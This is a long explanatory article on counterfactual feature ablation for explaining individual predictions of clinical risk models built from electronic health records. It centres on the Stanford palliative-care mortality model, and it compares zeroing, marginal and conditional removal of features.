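# Counterfactual Feature Ablation as an Explanation of Clinical Classifiers Built on Hospital Records

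## Hospital records, risk classifiers and two meanings of "counterfactual"

Counterfactual feature ablation is a method for explaining a single output of a predictive model. An analyst deletes one item from the input, reruns the model and records how far the output falls. In medicine, the item is usually a diagnosis, procedure, drug or visit in a patient's hospital record, and the output is a risk, such as the probability that the patient will die within a year. In the best-documented clinical use, *Improving palliative care with deep learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a Stanford model that identifies hospital patients who may need palliative care. The method takes little effort to run, but it is easy to misread, partly because "counterfactual" has an older meaning in medical research that concerns patients rather than models.

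### What a hospital record holds

An electronic health record is the database in which a hospital keeps what its staff order, measure, do and bill for. Most are closed to outsiders, but researchers can use MIMIC-IV, a de-identified database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes it table by table. The database covers adults who passed through the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. Its tables list admissions, transfers between wards, laboratory results, bacterial cultures, drug orders, doses given and billing entries, and a separate module holds discharge summaries and radiology reports. Later releases grew to about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations, according to *M3*, a paper on software for querying the database.

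Much of this material takes the form of codes, standard entries that each stand for a diagnosis, procedure, drug or visit. In ICD-9, the older version of the international classification of diseases, 197.7 stands for a cancer that has spread to the liver. Procedures and drugs have their own vocabularies, some of them very large. ICD-10-PCS, the American classification of hospital procedures, has 79,258 codes for fiscal year 2027, according to CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare.

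Diagnosis codes are produced for billing. At the Boston hospital, trained coders read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnoses to a stay. Johnson and colleagues caution against treating the order of those diagnoses as a ranking of importance, since the billing department has little incentive to order them accurately. A laboratory value, by contrast, is a measured number with a time attached.

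### From events to a row of numbers

A hospital record, once its tables are set aside, is a list of events in time order. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling*, write each event as a triple (*t*, *c*, *v*), where *t* is the time, *c* is the event type and *v* is the value, if there is one. The gaps between events are irregular, and several events can share one timestamp.

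Many classifiers cannot take such a list directly. They need a row of numbers that has the same length for every patient, with each number in a fixed position. Each of those numbers is a feature. The commonest way to build the row is to count: choose a prediction date, divide the time before it into windows, and count how often each code occurs in each window. For code *g* and window *w*,

$$n_{g,w} = \text{number of events with type } g \text{ and time in } w.$$

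The Stanford model uses windows that reach back 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. An invented patient with a prediction date of 1 July has the liver code 197.7 recorded on 2 May, 20 June and 24 June, an abdominal scan on 20 June, and a prescription for the allergy drug loratadine on 2 May.

| Code | Last 30 days | 30–90 days | 90–180 days | 180–365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 197.7, cancer spread to the liver | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
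| Abdominal scan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loratadine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three codes have become twelve features, eight of them zero. Because each code contributes to several features, deleting 197.7 from this record changes two numbers in the row (the 2 and the 1 both become 0), while deleting a single feature changes one. Each code that other patients have but she doesn't adds four more zeros. Avati and colleagues had 13,654 features, of which the average patient had 74 above zero, so about 99.5% of the entries in their table were zero.

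Some designers shorten the row by merging codes. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) groups diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories, such as "ischemic heart diseases", and counts each category in two windows, the last year and everything earlier, which gives 776 features. The row is denser, but an explanation of it can identify only a category, not the particular diagnosis.

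Counting discards the order of events inside a window, and it suits codes better than laboratory values. A count of zero means the record has no such entry in that window, but a blood potassium of zero is impossible in a living person, so a designer who includes potassium must choose a value for patients who were never tested. Newer models avoid some of these problems by reading the list of events directly. Zhu and colleagues favour that representation because it needs neither fixed time intervals nor invented values for missing measurements.

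The older, count-based design still performs well. Gao and colleagues tested count-based models on eight prediction tasks against a transformer, a neural network that reads the coded events in sequence, and against a pipeline in which one language model summarises the record and a second model classifies the summary. They scored each by how well it ranked patients who had the outcome above patients who did not. Using each patient's earliest prediction date, the count-based models scored highest on five tasks and the language-model pipeline on three. The summarisers were small open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest language models of late 2026.

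### What the classifier returns

A classifier is a function that takes the row and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its designers adjust its weights until its outputs match the known outcomes of past patients as closely as possible. If it is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients who score 0.20 go on to have the outcome.

The same score can be written as a probability *p*, a log-probability ln *p*, or log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. For *p* = 0.20, the log-probability is −1.61, the odds are 0.25 and the log-odds are −1.39.

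Influence, the fall in the output when someone ablates a code, depends on the scale. Here are three invented patients, each of whom loses exactly 0.10 in probability after one deletion:

| Risk before | Risk after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

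Log-probability measures proportional change. A fall of 0.69 means that the risk has halved, as when it drops from 0.20 to 0.10. The same ten-point drop from 0.90 to 0.80 lowers log-probability by only 0.12. Log-odds magnify changes near both 0 and 1, so the two drops come out equal. Avati and colleagues report the fall in log-probability, so their influence values are not comparable with those another team computes in percentage points.

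Log-odds are also useful because many classifiers compute them internally. These classifiers add up a score *z* and convert it to a probability at the last step with the logistic function, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which makes *z* the log-odds. In logistic regression, the simplest such model, each feature adds its count times a fixed weight to *z*. If a code has a weight of 0.4 and occurs twice, deleting both occurrences lowers the log-odds by 0.8 whatever else the record contains, and an analyst can calculate this from the weights. In a deep neural network, the effect of one count depends on the others, so the analyst has to run the model with and without the code and compare the outputs.

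### One prediction or the whole model

Explaining why a model gave a particular patient a high score is a different task from explaining how the model behaves in general. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls the first kind of explanation local and the second global. Avati and colleagues wanted local explanations. They point out that raising the count for brain cancer from zero sharply increases the predicted chance of death, so brain cancer matters to the model in general, but this does not help explain the score of a patient who does not have it. Their method therefore deletes only what the patient's record contains.

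Averages over many patients can also hide what drives a single score. Suppose one code appears in 1 patient in 1,000 and lowers the risk by 0.30 when deleted, while another appears in half of all patients and lowers it by 0.01. Averaged over everyone, the rare code has an influence of 0.0003 and the common one 0.005, so a global ranking puts the common code first, even though deleting the rare code has 30 times the effect in a patient who has both.

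Ablation of this kind belongs to a family of 26 explanation methods that Covert and colleagues sort by how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the result. The Stanford method deletes one code at a time and measures the predicted risk for one patient. In this literature, "feature ablation" can also mean training a new model without the feature and comparing the two models' errors. This retraining ablation shows what a different model can do without the feature.

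### Uses of "counterfactual"

*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual as an IF-THEN statement whose IF part is untrue. In medical data science, the word refers to three kinds of counterfactual, two about a model and one about a patient.

Ablation produces a counterfactual statement about a model, such as "if this code had been absent from the input, the output would have been 0.10 instead of 0.20." Covert and colleagues, borrowing from psychology, call this a subtractive counterfactual. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that an analyst can observe the changed output directly by changing the input, so it doesn't have to be estimated.

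The other question about a model is what smallest change of input would produce a given output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, made this form well known with the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and would have received the loan at £45,000. Their method searches for an altered row that reaches the target score and stays as close as possible to the original. It divides each change by how much that feature usually varies, so a large change in a volatile measurement counts no more than a small change in a stable one. They also trained a network to predict diabetes in women of Pima heritage and asked what would bring each woman's score to about 0.5. For one woman, the answer was a two-hour insulin level of 154.3. In *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), the explanation is a second, possibly fictitious patient who matches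 the first except on two features and is predicted to die instead of survive.

The two procedures can give quite different answers for the same patient. Suppose a hospital sends an alert at a risk of 0.50 and a patient scores 0.62. Deleting code A lowers the score to 0.55, deleting code B lowers it to 0.54, and deleting both lowers it to 0.44. Ablation reports an influence of 0.07 for A and 0.08 for B. A search for deletions that cancel the alert returns A and B together, because neither deletion is enough alone. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that a feature can have a large effect on the score and none on the decision, so they prefer to explain decisions by sets of inputs that flip them.

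Not everyone would call ablation counterfactual. Shmueli and colleagues reserve "counterfactual explanation" for changes that alter the predicted class, and they exclude SHAP, a popular method that divides a numerical score among the features. By that rule, a reported fall in risk does not qualify either, although it does satisfy their own IF-THEN definition. The broader use of the term is now common enough that readers cannot tell from the label alone which procedure someone ran.

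In epidemiology, a counterfactual question is about the patient, such as whether this person's illness would have persisted without the treatment. In the notation of *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, treatment *t* has an effect on person *i*, compared with the alternative *c*, if the outcomes *Y*(*i*,*t*) and *Y*(*i*,*c*) differ. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes, because a person either receives the treatment or does not, so they compare groups under assumptions about how the groups differ. *Unraveling Causality* describes this counterfactual approach as the dominant way of thinking about causes in epidemiology.

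Gao and colleagues found that beta-blocker prescriptions ranked among the leading contributors to their model's predictions of heart attack. Deleting the prescription from a record shows what the model predicts without that entry. It doesn't show whether the patient would have been safer without the drug, which doctors often prescribe to people who already have heart trouble. The usual wording blurs this distinction. Avati and colleagues describe their deletion as a test of how the risk would change "if this patient was not diagnosed with XYZ", which could refer to the entry or to the disease, although their procedure changes only the entry.

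### Views in dispute

Four views of ablation recur in the literature and in clinical practice:

- Changing a model's inputs and watching its output correctly reports what the model uses, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, maintain.
- The altered record must describe a plausible patient, a requirement close to the position of Covert and colleagues that removal should follow the patterns in the data.
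- Influential features point to risk factors, a term that, as Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, observe, covers both predictors and causes of disease.
- Explanations at the bedside should give way to validation, meaning tests of how well the model performs on patients.

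## The ablation procedure in a palliative-care model, step by step

The use of ablation to explain single predictions from hospital records dates from November 2017, when Avati and colleagues at Stanford presented their palliative-care model at a bioinformatics conference. They published a longer journal version in December 2018. Engineers had already used ablation to find which inputs a neural network needed. The Stanford team applied it to one patient at a time and listed the resulting drops in predicted risk next to the score.

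### Death as a stand-in for palliative need

Palliative care relieves the symptoms of serious illness and helps patients plan treatment around their wishes. Some patients receive it alongside treatment meant to cure. According to a registry estimate cited by Avati and colleagues, 7% to 8% of admissions to American hospitals need palliative care, and fewer than half of those receive it. Doctors tend to overestimate how long their patients will live, and there are too few palliative specialists to read every chart.

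A classifier could search charts for patients who need palliative care, but it has to be trained on past cases with known answers, and the criteria for that need are hard to state exactly. So Avati and colleagues trained their model to predict death 3 to 12 months ahead instead. They reason that a referral in the last three months of life usually comes too late to arrange care. Beyond twelve months, predictions become unreliable, and a scarce service would go to people with less immediate needs.

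Each patient enters the training data once, with a prediction date that divides the record into a known past and a future to predict. For a patient who died, this date is the earliest recorded visit that falls 3 to 12 months before death and at least a year after the first visit. For a survivor, it is the latest visit followed by at least 12 more months of hospital contact. In both groups, hospital admissions take priority over other visits. For an admission, the prediction date moves to the second day of the stay, because staff usually enter the first tests and diagnoses within 24 hours.

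These rules selected 221,284 of about 2 million people, and 15,713 (7%) of those selected had died. No patient in the training data died within three months of their prediction date, but a hospital that runs the model on every admission will also score patients who die that soon.

### From the record to a score

The model's code counts cover diagnoses, procedures, drugs and encounters, which are types of contact with the hospital such as an outpatient visit or a scan. For each category of code, Avati and colleagues add seven summary statistics over the whole year: the number of different codes, the total number of codes, and the maximum, minimum, range, mean and variance of codes per day. The remaining features in the row are age, gender, race and ethnicity.

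They then discarded every feature that occurred in 100 or fewer patients, which left a final set of 13,654. The average patient has 74 features above zero, and the most for any patient is 892. A diagnosis too rare to pass the cutoff has no feature of its own, so it can affect the score only through the summary statistics.

The row is the input to a neural network with 18 hidden layers of 512 units each. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer converts the result to a probability. The network has about 11.5 million weights, far too many for anyone to explain a prediction by reading them.

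Avati and colleagues tested the model on 22,134 patients whom they had kept out of training, 1,606 of whom had died. They report several measures:

- The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.93. If someone picks one patient who died and one who survived at random, the model gives the higher score to the one who died 93% of the time.
- Average precision was 0.69. Precision is the share of flagged patients who died, and this measure averages it over all possible cutoffs. Random guessing would score about 0.07, the share of deaths in the data.
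- At the cutoff where precision reaches 0.9, the model finds 34% of the deaths. In the test set, that means about 546 deaths found at the price of about 61 false alarms.
- The Brier score, the mean squared gap between prediction and outcome, was 0.042. Giving everyone the same 7% risk would score 0.066.

Performance was lower for patients who were in hospital on their prediction date, the group the palliative team can most easily reach, with an AUROC of 0.87 and an average precision of 0.65.

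### Why the method only deletes

Avati and colleagues give three reasons for deleting codes that a patient has instead of adding codes that the patient lacks. First, hospital staff generally add to a record without removing anything, so the features are counts, or statistics of counts, that cannot fall below zero. Second, the palliative team wants to know why a patient scored high. Explaining a healthy person's low score would mean listing diseases the person does not have, such as brain cancer and pneumonia. Third, as their brain-cancer example showed, adding an absent code reveals little about the patient.

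Errors stay in the record because staff rarely remove entries. According to Stanford Medicine's *Compassionate intelligence*, a magazine article about the hospital's pilot, an early version of the algorithm put a patient on the high-risk list because someone had ordered an MRI scan under the insurance code for a brain tumor. The doctor later wrote "No brain tumor" in the record, but the algorithm still counted the code. Ablation suits this kind of error because deleting the code and rerunning the model would show how much the score depended on it, and a doctor who knew the patient would recognise the entry as wrong.

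### The procedure

1. Run the model on the patient's full record and note the score, *p*₀.
2. Pick one code that the record contains and delete every occurrence of it.
3. Rebuild the row of features from the shortened record.
4. Run the same model, with the same weights, on the new row and note the new score, *p*₁.
5. Record the fall from *p*₀ to *p*₁ as the influence of that code.
6. Put the code back and repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other diagnosis, procedure, drug and encounter code in the record.
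7. Set the patient's age to zero, rerun the model and record the fall. Restore the age, swap the patient's sex and do the same.
8. Sort the codes by influence and report the top five in each category, leaving out any whose deletion did not lower the score.

Step 2 removes the code from all four windows at once, because the model could still respond to a cancer if its code remained in any of them. Step 7 oddly gives a newborn an old person's illnesses. Race and ethnicity are also inputs, but no step changes them, so the explanation cannot show whether they affected the score.

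Avati and colleagues do not say whether step 3 recalculates the summary statistics, though their phrase "create a new feature vector" suggests that it does. Suppose a record has 20 different codes, one of which occurs 16 times. If that code is deleted and the statistics are recalculated, the number of different codes falls to 19 and the total falls by 16, so the code's measured influence includes the effect of these lower counts. Without recalculation, the row still has a count of 20 different codes when only 19 remain.

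The paper also reports influences for the summary statistics, which have no occurrences to delete as codes do. Each statistic was probably set to zero, but that would give the model a code count of zero for a patient with 20 codes. Anyone who reproduces the procedure has to choose how to ablate the statistics, and different choices can give different influences for the same patient.

Ablation takes little computation. Deleting an absent code changes nothing, so the analyst needs only one model run for each code present. The average patient has 74 non-zero features, which represent at most 74 codes because some are summary statistics or demographic entries and one code can fill up to four features. With the original run and the two runs for age and sex, an average explanation takes at most 77 runs, and the fullest record takes at most 895. Each run takes about 11.5 million multiplications,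 so an average explanation needs fewer than a billion, which an ordinary computer completes in under a second.

### Two published patients

Avati and colleagues print the results for two patients, each picked at random from among those with high scores. One died within the predicted period. This patient was 81 years old, had spent 60 days as an inpatient and scored 0.946. The largest influences were these:

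| Entry in the record | Value | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| History of bladder cancer | 4 | 0.0051 |
| History of prostate cancer | 5 | 0.0019 |
| Pathology consultation during surgery | 1 | 0.0017 |
| Radiology procedure through a catheter | 1 | 0.0014 |
| MRI and CT scans of the spine | 1 | 0.0013 |
| Lung failure after injury or surgery | 1 | 0.0012 |
| Scan encounters | 21 | 0.0012 |
| Number of different diagnosis and procedure codes | 76 | 0.0011 |
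| Age | 81 | 0.0010 |

No single deletion lowers the score below 0.94. The influences of all fifteen entries on the list add up to only 0.0187, which can happen when several codes carry the same information. The list shows a clinician that the model responds slightly to the old cancers, but not what keeps the score so high.

The list contains no drugs. It includes only factors whose deletion lowered the score, so the record may have held no drug codes, or deleting them may never have done so. The second explanation is more likely because the patient had spent 60 days in hospital.

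The other patient scored 0.909 but survived the year, so the prediction was a false positive. The high score is understandable, since the record contains 16 codes for cancer that had spread to the liver and three for rectal cancer. The influences are far larger for this patient than for the first. Scan encounters have the largest, at 0.2239, probably because doctors scan the patients they worry about. The liver cancer follows at 0.1299 and the rectal cancer at 0.1254. Among the drugs, darbepoetin alfa, a treatment for anemia, has an influence of 0.0619 and the allergy drug loratadine 0.0247, but this does not mean that either drug endangered the patient.

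Reporting five factors per category somewhat distorts the explanation. Two of the five procedure factors are the maximum number of codes in a day and the range of codes per day. Both equal 6 for this patient, and their influences are 0.0234 and 0.0233, so the list includes practically the same fact twice. The fifth drug factor is a summary statistic with an influence of 0.0015. A sixth diagnosis could have had several times that influence and still been left out.

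### Two definitions of influence

The 2017 and 2018 papers define influence differently. Avati and colleagues first defined it as the drop in probability:

$$I = p_0 - p_1.$$

In the journal version, Avati and colleagues define it as the drop in log-probability:

$$I = \ln p_0 - \ln p_1 = \ln\frac{p_0}{p_1}.$$

The influences printed for both patients are nevertheless identical in the two papers, to the fourth decimal place. The same numbers cannot fit both formulas, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong. To recover the score after a deletion, a reader subtracts the influence from *p*₀ under the 2017 definition and multiplies *p*₀ by e^(−*I*) under the 2018 one. For the patient who scored 0.909, the results are:

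| Deleted entry | Printed influence | New score if influence is a drop in probability | New score if influence is a drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan encounters | 0.2239 | 0.685 | 0.727 |
| Cancer spread to the liver | 0.1299 | 0.779 | 0.798 |
| Rectal cancer | 0.1254 | 0.784 | 0.802 |
| Darbepoetin alfa | 0.0619 | 0.847 | 0.854 |
| Loratadine | 0.0247 | 0.884 | 0.887 |

The last column assumes natural logarithms because the journal version does not give the base. With base-10 logarithms, deleting the scan encounters would lower the score to 0.543, a much larger effect.

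The ambiguity doesn't change the ranking of deletions for a single patient, because *p*₀ is fixed and both formulas assign the largest influence to the deletion that leaves the lowest *p*₁. It does affect comparisons between patients and any claim about how far a deletion moves the risk. For example, the two definitions give opposite answers about whether a patient would still cross a cutoff of 0.70 without the scans.

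At a cutoff of 0.90, both definitions give the same troubling result. Of the 19 factors listed for this patient, 15, including loratadine, bring the score below 0.90 when deleted alone. The patient starts only just above the cutoff, so almost any deletion looks decisive, even though most of these entries move the risk by only a few points.

### What the chart review tested

To check whether predicted death was a reasonable proxy for palliative need, Avati and colleagues drew 50 patients at random from the high-scoring part of the test set, where precision was 0.9. The palliative care team read their charts and judged all 50 appropriate for referral on the prediction date, including those who lived more than a year. If the team judged correctly, the true rate of inappropriate referrals in this high-scoring group is unlikely to exceed about 6%.

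The reviewers assessed whether the patient should have been referred, which does not measure the quality of the explanations. A model can select the right patients while its explanation lists the wrong reasons. The reviewers also looked only at patients with high scores, so they could not find people whom the model had missed.

A later Stanford study, *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020), dealt with the second weakness. It replaced the network with gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. For two months in 2019, an experienced palliative-care nurse reviewed the charts of each day's new general medicine patients in random order, without seeing any model output, and answered whether each patient's death within twelve months would be a surprise.

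The researchers could match 178 of these patients to the data, and for 29.2% of them the nurse would not have been surprised. The model's scores distinguished this group from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.92). This is a fairer test of the score than the 50 charts because the sample included patients at every level of risk, but it did not examine explanations either.

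It is also unclear how far explanations reached the people making referrals. The program generates an ablation report with each prediction, according to the project's web page (Stanford ML Group, *We build a program using Deep Learning to automatically identify hospitalized patients*). By September 2018, the palliative care physician Stephanie Harman was receiving a daily email listing newly admitted patients with a predicted risk of 90% or more (Hansen, 2018, *How AI can improve end-of-life care*). The email gave no reasons for listing a patient (Stanford Medicine), and Harman decided whom to see by reading the records. The system was later introduced on the hospital's general medicine service (Avati, 2022, *AI-enabled palliative care*, doctoral thesis), where staff see only a high-risk flag (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2022, *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows*).

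Rongali, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, did ask doctors about the explanations. Their model predicts death among intensive-care patients from diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. Much as at Stanford, they zeroed out each feature in turn and recorded the drop in predicted probability. Five physicians who did not know the model's ranking then rated 30 features for clinical relevance on a scale from 1 to 5.

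Twelve of those features came from one randomly chosen patient. For these, the physicians' ratings correlated with the model's influences at 0.58 on average, compared with 0.71 among the physicians. This is modest evidence, since a correlation of 0.58 over twelve points is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.87. The other 18 features came from a ranking for the whole population, and their average correlations were negative: −0.19 for diagnoses, −0.43 for drugs and −0.37 for laboratory results. Rongali and colleagues attribute this to severe diseases that are rare in the population as a whole. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the explanations were plausible, because the physicians rated what matters in medicine and could not observe what the model responded to.

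### A variant that switches off parts of the network

The Stanford procedure changes the record and leaves the network alone, whereas the procedure for a later model of hospital readmission changes the network and leaves the record alone. Azzalini, Dolci and Vagaggini (2023), in *An Interpretable Deep-Learning Framework for Predicting Hospital Readmissions from Electronic Health Records*, predict whether an intensive-care patient will return to hospital within 30 or 180 days of discharge. Their network processes the patient's diagnosis and procedure codes admission by admission, along with the time between admissions. They first tried LIME, which explains a single prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results, but found their input too awkward to alter.

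They built their alternative on an idea from *Predicting readmission risk from doctors' notes* (Craig, Arias and Gillman, 2017). The model in that paper scans a discharge note with filters that each respond to certain three-word phrases, and keeps only the strongest response of each filter. After this step, called max pooling, each remaining number traces back to one phrase. The output layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products, so an analyst can read a phrase's contribution directly, without rerunning the model.

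The network of Azzalini and colleagues has further layers after the pooling step, so they have to rerun that part:

1. For each filter, note which code produced its strongest response.
2. To test a code, find every filter that it won and set those filters' pooled responses to zero.
3. Run the remaining layers and record how far the predicted probability of readmission falls.

In their illustration, the probability falls from 90% to 60%, so the code contributes 30 percentage points.

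They describe the result as the prediction without those events in the record, but deleting the events can give a different prediction. Suppose a filter responds with 2.0 to code A and 1.8 to code B. Deleting A lowers the pooled response only to 1.8, because B becomes the strongest match, while switching the filter off lowers it to 0. The variant can therefore assign A a large contribution even when B would have replaced it, and it assigns B nothing unless B is the strongest match for another filter.

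In the worked example, the patient had a predicted readmission probability of 93.4% and did return within 30 days. Acute respiratory failure contributed 18.90 points in the earlier admission, and a bloodstream infection with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, contributed 12.38 in the later one. Twelve of the 30 entries contributed exactly zero, including severe sepsis in the earlier admission. The network for this task has only 22 filters, and a code that none of them selects scores zero however serious the illness. The method does show differences over time, because it scores each occurrence of a code separately. Acute kidney failure contributed nothing in the earlier admission and 5.95 points in the later one.

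Azzalini and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of readmitted and other patients, but only about 6% of admissions in the full data led to a return within 30 days. If the scores are accurate for the balanced sample, and that sample represents both groups fairly, a score of 93.4% corresponds to a risk of about 47% among all patients. Switching off the respiratory failure code lowers the score to 74.5%, which corresponds to a risk of about 16%. The change is therefore 19 percentage points in the score and about 31 in the estimated risk.

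Azzalini and colleagues also averaged the contributions over many admissions to see which codes weigh most overall. For 30-day readmission, an accidental cut during an operation came first at 6.16 points, followed by the placement of a central venous catheter at 5.21 and a history of breast cancer at 5.14. For 180 days, an unruptured brain aneurysm came first at 7.31. They took the prominence of heart, liver and lung conditions in these lists as validation of the model, which is again a judgement of plausibility.

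## What should replace a deleted item

When Avati and colleagues delete a code, they put zeros in its place, because the row cannot have blanks. An analyst removing a feature must therefore choose a replacement value or train a different model. The choice can change a code's influence by a factor of ten, and researchers disagree about which option is right.

### A worked example

Suppose code A is a cancer diagnosis and code B is chemotherapy. Most patients who have one also have the other. The table gives the number of patients with each combination and the risk a hypothetical model predicts for them.

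| Codes in the record | Patients per 1,000 | Model's risk |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 0.40 |
| A only | 10 | 0.30 |
| B only | 10 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 880 | 0.05 |

A patient with codes A and B scores 0.40. To measure A's influence, an analyst keeps B in the record and replaces A in one of three ways.

- **Zeroing** sets A to zero. The model returns 0.15, its risk for B only, so the influence is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25.
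- **Marginal removal** averages the output over the values that A takes in the whole population. A occurs in 110 of 1,000 patients, so the average is 0.11 × 0.40 + 0.89 × 0.15 = 0.178, and the influence is 0.22.
- **Conditional removal** averages only over patients who match on the remaining features, here the 110 patients with B. Of these, 100 also have A, so the average is 0.909 × 0.40 + 0.091 × 0.15 = 0.377, and the influence is 0.02.

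One formula covers all three. If a code is either present or absent, and influence is a fall in probability, then

$$I = (1 - q)\,\bigl[f(\text{with the code}) - f(\text{without the code})\bigr],$$

where *f* is the model and *q* is the share of the reference patients who have the code. For zeroing, *q* is 0. For marginal removal it is 0.11, and for conditional removal 0.909. The formula holds for any model, however complicated, because the other features stay fixed.

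Zeroing and marginal removal nearly agree on rare codes. If 1% of patients have a code, marginal removal gives 99% of the influence that zeroing gives. Most codes in a hospital record are rare, which is why the Stanford table consisted almost entirely of zeros. Both methods differ more from conditional removal than from each other.

### Removal as an experiment on the model

Janzing and colleagues start from the fact that a classifier is a program whose inputs cause its output. Changing an input and watching the output is therefore a controlled experiment, and its result is valid regardless of how diseases, drugs and deaths are related.

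They separate a patient's true features, written X̃, from the numbers fed to the algorithm, written *X*. Normally the two are equal, because the software copies the record into the row. If an analyst deletes the cancer code, the patient still has cancer (X̃ is unchanged), but the model receives a zero. The deletion changes only *X*, so the analyst needs no theory of how cancer leads to chemotherapy.

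The argument then uses the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which *do*(*X* = *x*) means that someone sets *X* to *x*, rather than observing that *X* is *x*. For example, 91% of patients whose records contain code B also have code A. If an analyst types B into the rows of 1,000 randomly chosen patients, only 11% have A, the same as before, because typing a code into one column does not change another.

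Let *T* be the features to keep and T̄ the features to remove. Setting the kept features to the patient's values leaves the others distributed as they are in the population, so the model's average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})].$$

*Y* is the model's output, not the patient's outcome. The right-hand side is marginal removal, which holds the kept features at the patient's values, draws the removed ones from the whole population, and averages the model's output. In the example, *T* contains only B, and the result is 0.178. If the analyst removes several features, the formula draws their values together from real patients, which preserves the relationships among them and breaks only their relationships with the kept features.

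Zeroing is an experiment on the model in the same sense. The analyst sets A to 0 and B to 1 and observes 0.15. Marginal removal differs because it compares the patient with the population instead of with a fixed value.

Janzing and colleagues apply this reasoning to the software package SHAP. Its designers, Lundberg and Lee, defined removal as conditional but used marginal removal as an approximation because conditional removal was hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal was the right quantity to use, and that other researchers who tried to improve the approximation by bringing it closer to conditional removal made it worse.

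They tested the claim on linear models, where they could calculate each feature's contribution by hand as its weight times the distance between its value and its average. Over 1,000 runs with simulated data, and again with motion data from smartphones, the attributions from marginal removal came closer to these contributions than those from conditional removal. Marginal removal was especially accurate for features with a weight of zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear model marginal removal is designed to return exactly the contribution they chose as the correct answer. The test therefore shows that conditional removal measures something else, which its supporters would accept.

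### Removal that follows the data

Covert and colleagues start instead from what a classifier estimates, which is the probability of an outcome given everything in the record. After an analyst removes a feature, the new output should therefore estimate the probability of that outcome given everything that remains.

The argument is part of the framework in which they sort explanation methods by three choices. Each choice has several options:

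1. **How to remove a feature.** The options include zeros, other fixed values, averages over marginal or conditional distributions, and separately trained models.
2. **Which behaviour to measure.** This may be the predicted risk for one patient, the error of that one prediction, or the error over a whole dataset.
3. **How to summarise the result.** An analyst can remove one feature from the full set, add one feature to an empty set, or use the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over all orders of adding features.

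Prediction Difference Analysis differs from the Stanford method only in using approximate conditional removal instead of zeros. Any way of removing features can be combined with any way of scoring their effect, and Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new.

Their case for conditional removal rests on the laws of probability. In the worked example, the model returns 0.40 for the 100 patients with both codes and 0.15 for the 10 patients with B only. The average risk for all patients with B must then be (100 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.15) / 110 = 0.377. An analyst who removes A by zeroing gets 0.15. If anyone reads this as the risk of a patient about whom only B is known, it contradicts the model's own figures for that group. Covert and colleagues prove that only one rule always avoids such contradictions:

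$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

where *S* is the set of remaining features. This is conditional removal. They call a removal rule consistent with a population if its outputs obey the laws of probability there, and they work out the population with which each rule is consistent.

| Removal rule | Population with which it is consistent |
|---|---|
| Conditional removal | The real one |
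| A separately trained model for each set of features | The real one, if every model is optimal |
| Marginal removal | The real one, if all features are independent |
| Zeros or other fixed values | One in which every feature always has its fixed value |

Replacing deleted features with zero is a poor choice because it is consistent only with a hospital in which every record is empty. Replacing a feature with its average has a similar problem. In the example, A has an average of 0.11, so the model would receive a patient whose cancer diagnosis is coded as 0.11 instead of 0 or 1. Covert and colleagues note that using the average approximates conditional removal only if the features are independent and the model is linear, which is seldom true of the models that need explaining.

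Supporters of ablation also appeal to the way people reason about causes. Philosophers call the subtractive counterfactual the method of difference, one of five methods for finding causes that John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. It compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If the effect occurs in only one of them, the differing circumstance is the cause or part of it. Ablation deliberately creates such a pair, with two rows that differ in one code.

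Mill's method does not specify which value the second row should contain. To choose one, Covert and colleagues draw on Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people imagine a bad event turning out differently. People tend to replace a surprising detail with an ordinary one. Conditional removal resembles this, since it weights each alternative by how likely it is for this patient. The parallel is suggestive, but a finding about how people reimagine accidents is weak support for a rule about testing neural networks.

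### Records that no patient could have

Supporters of conditional removal object that the other two methods create off-distribution inputs, which are unlike any in the training data. The Stanford procedure does this when it sets an 81-year-old's age to zero, or when it deletes a cancer code but leaves the chemotherapy. The network still returns a prediction for such a record, but training included no similar patients whose outcomes could have corrected that prediction.

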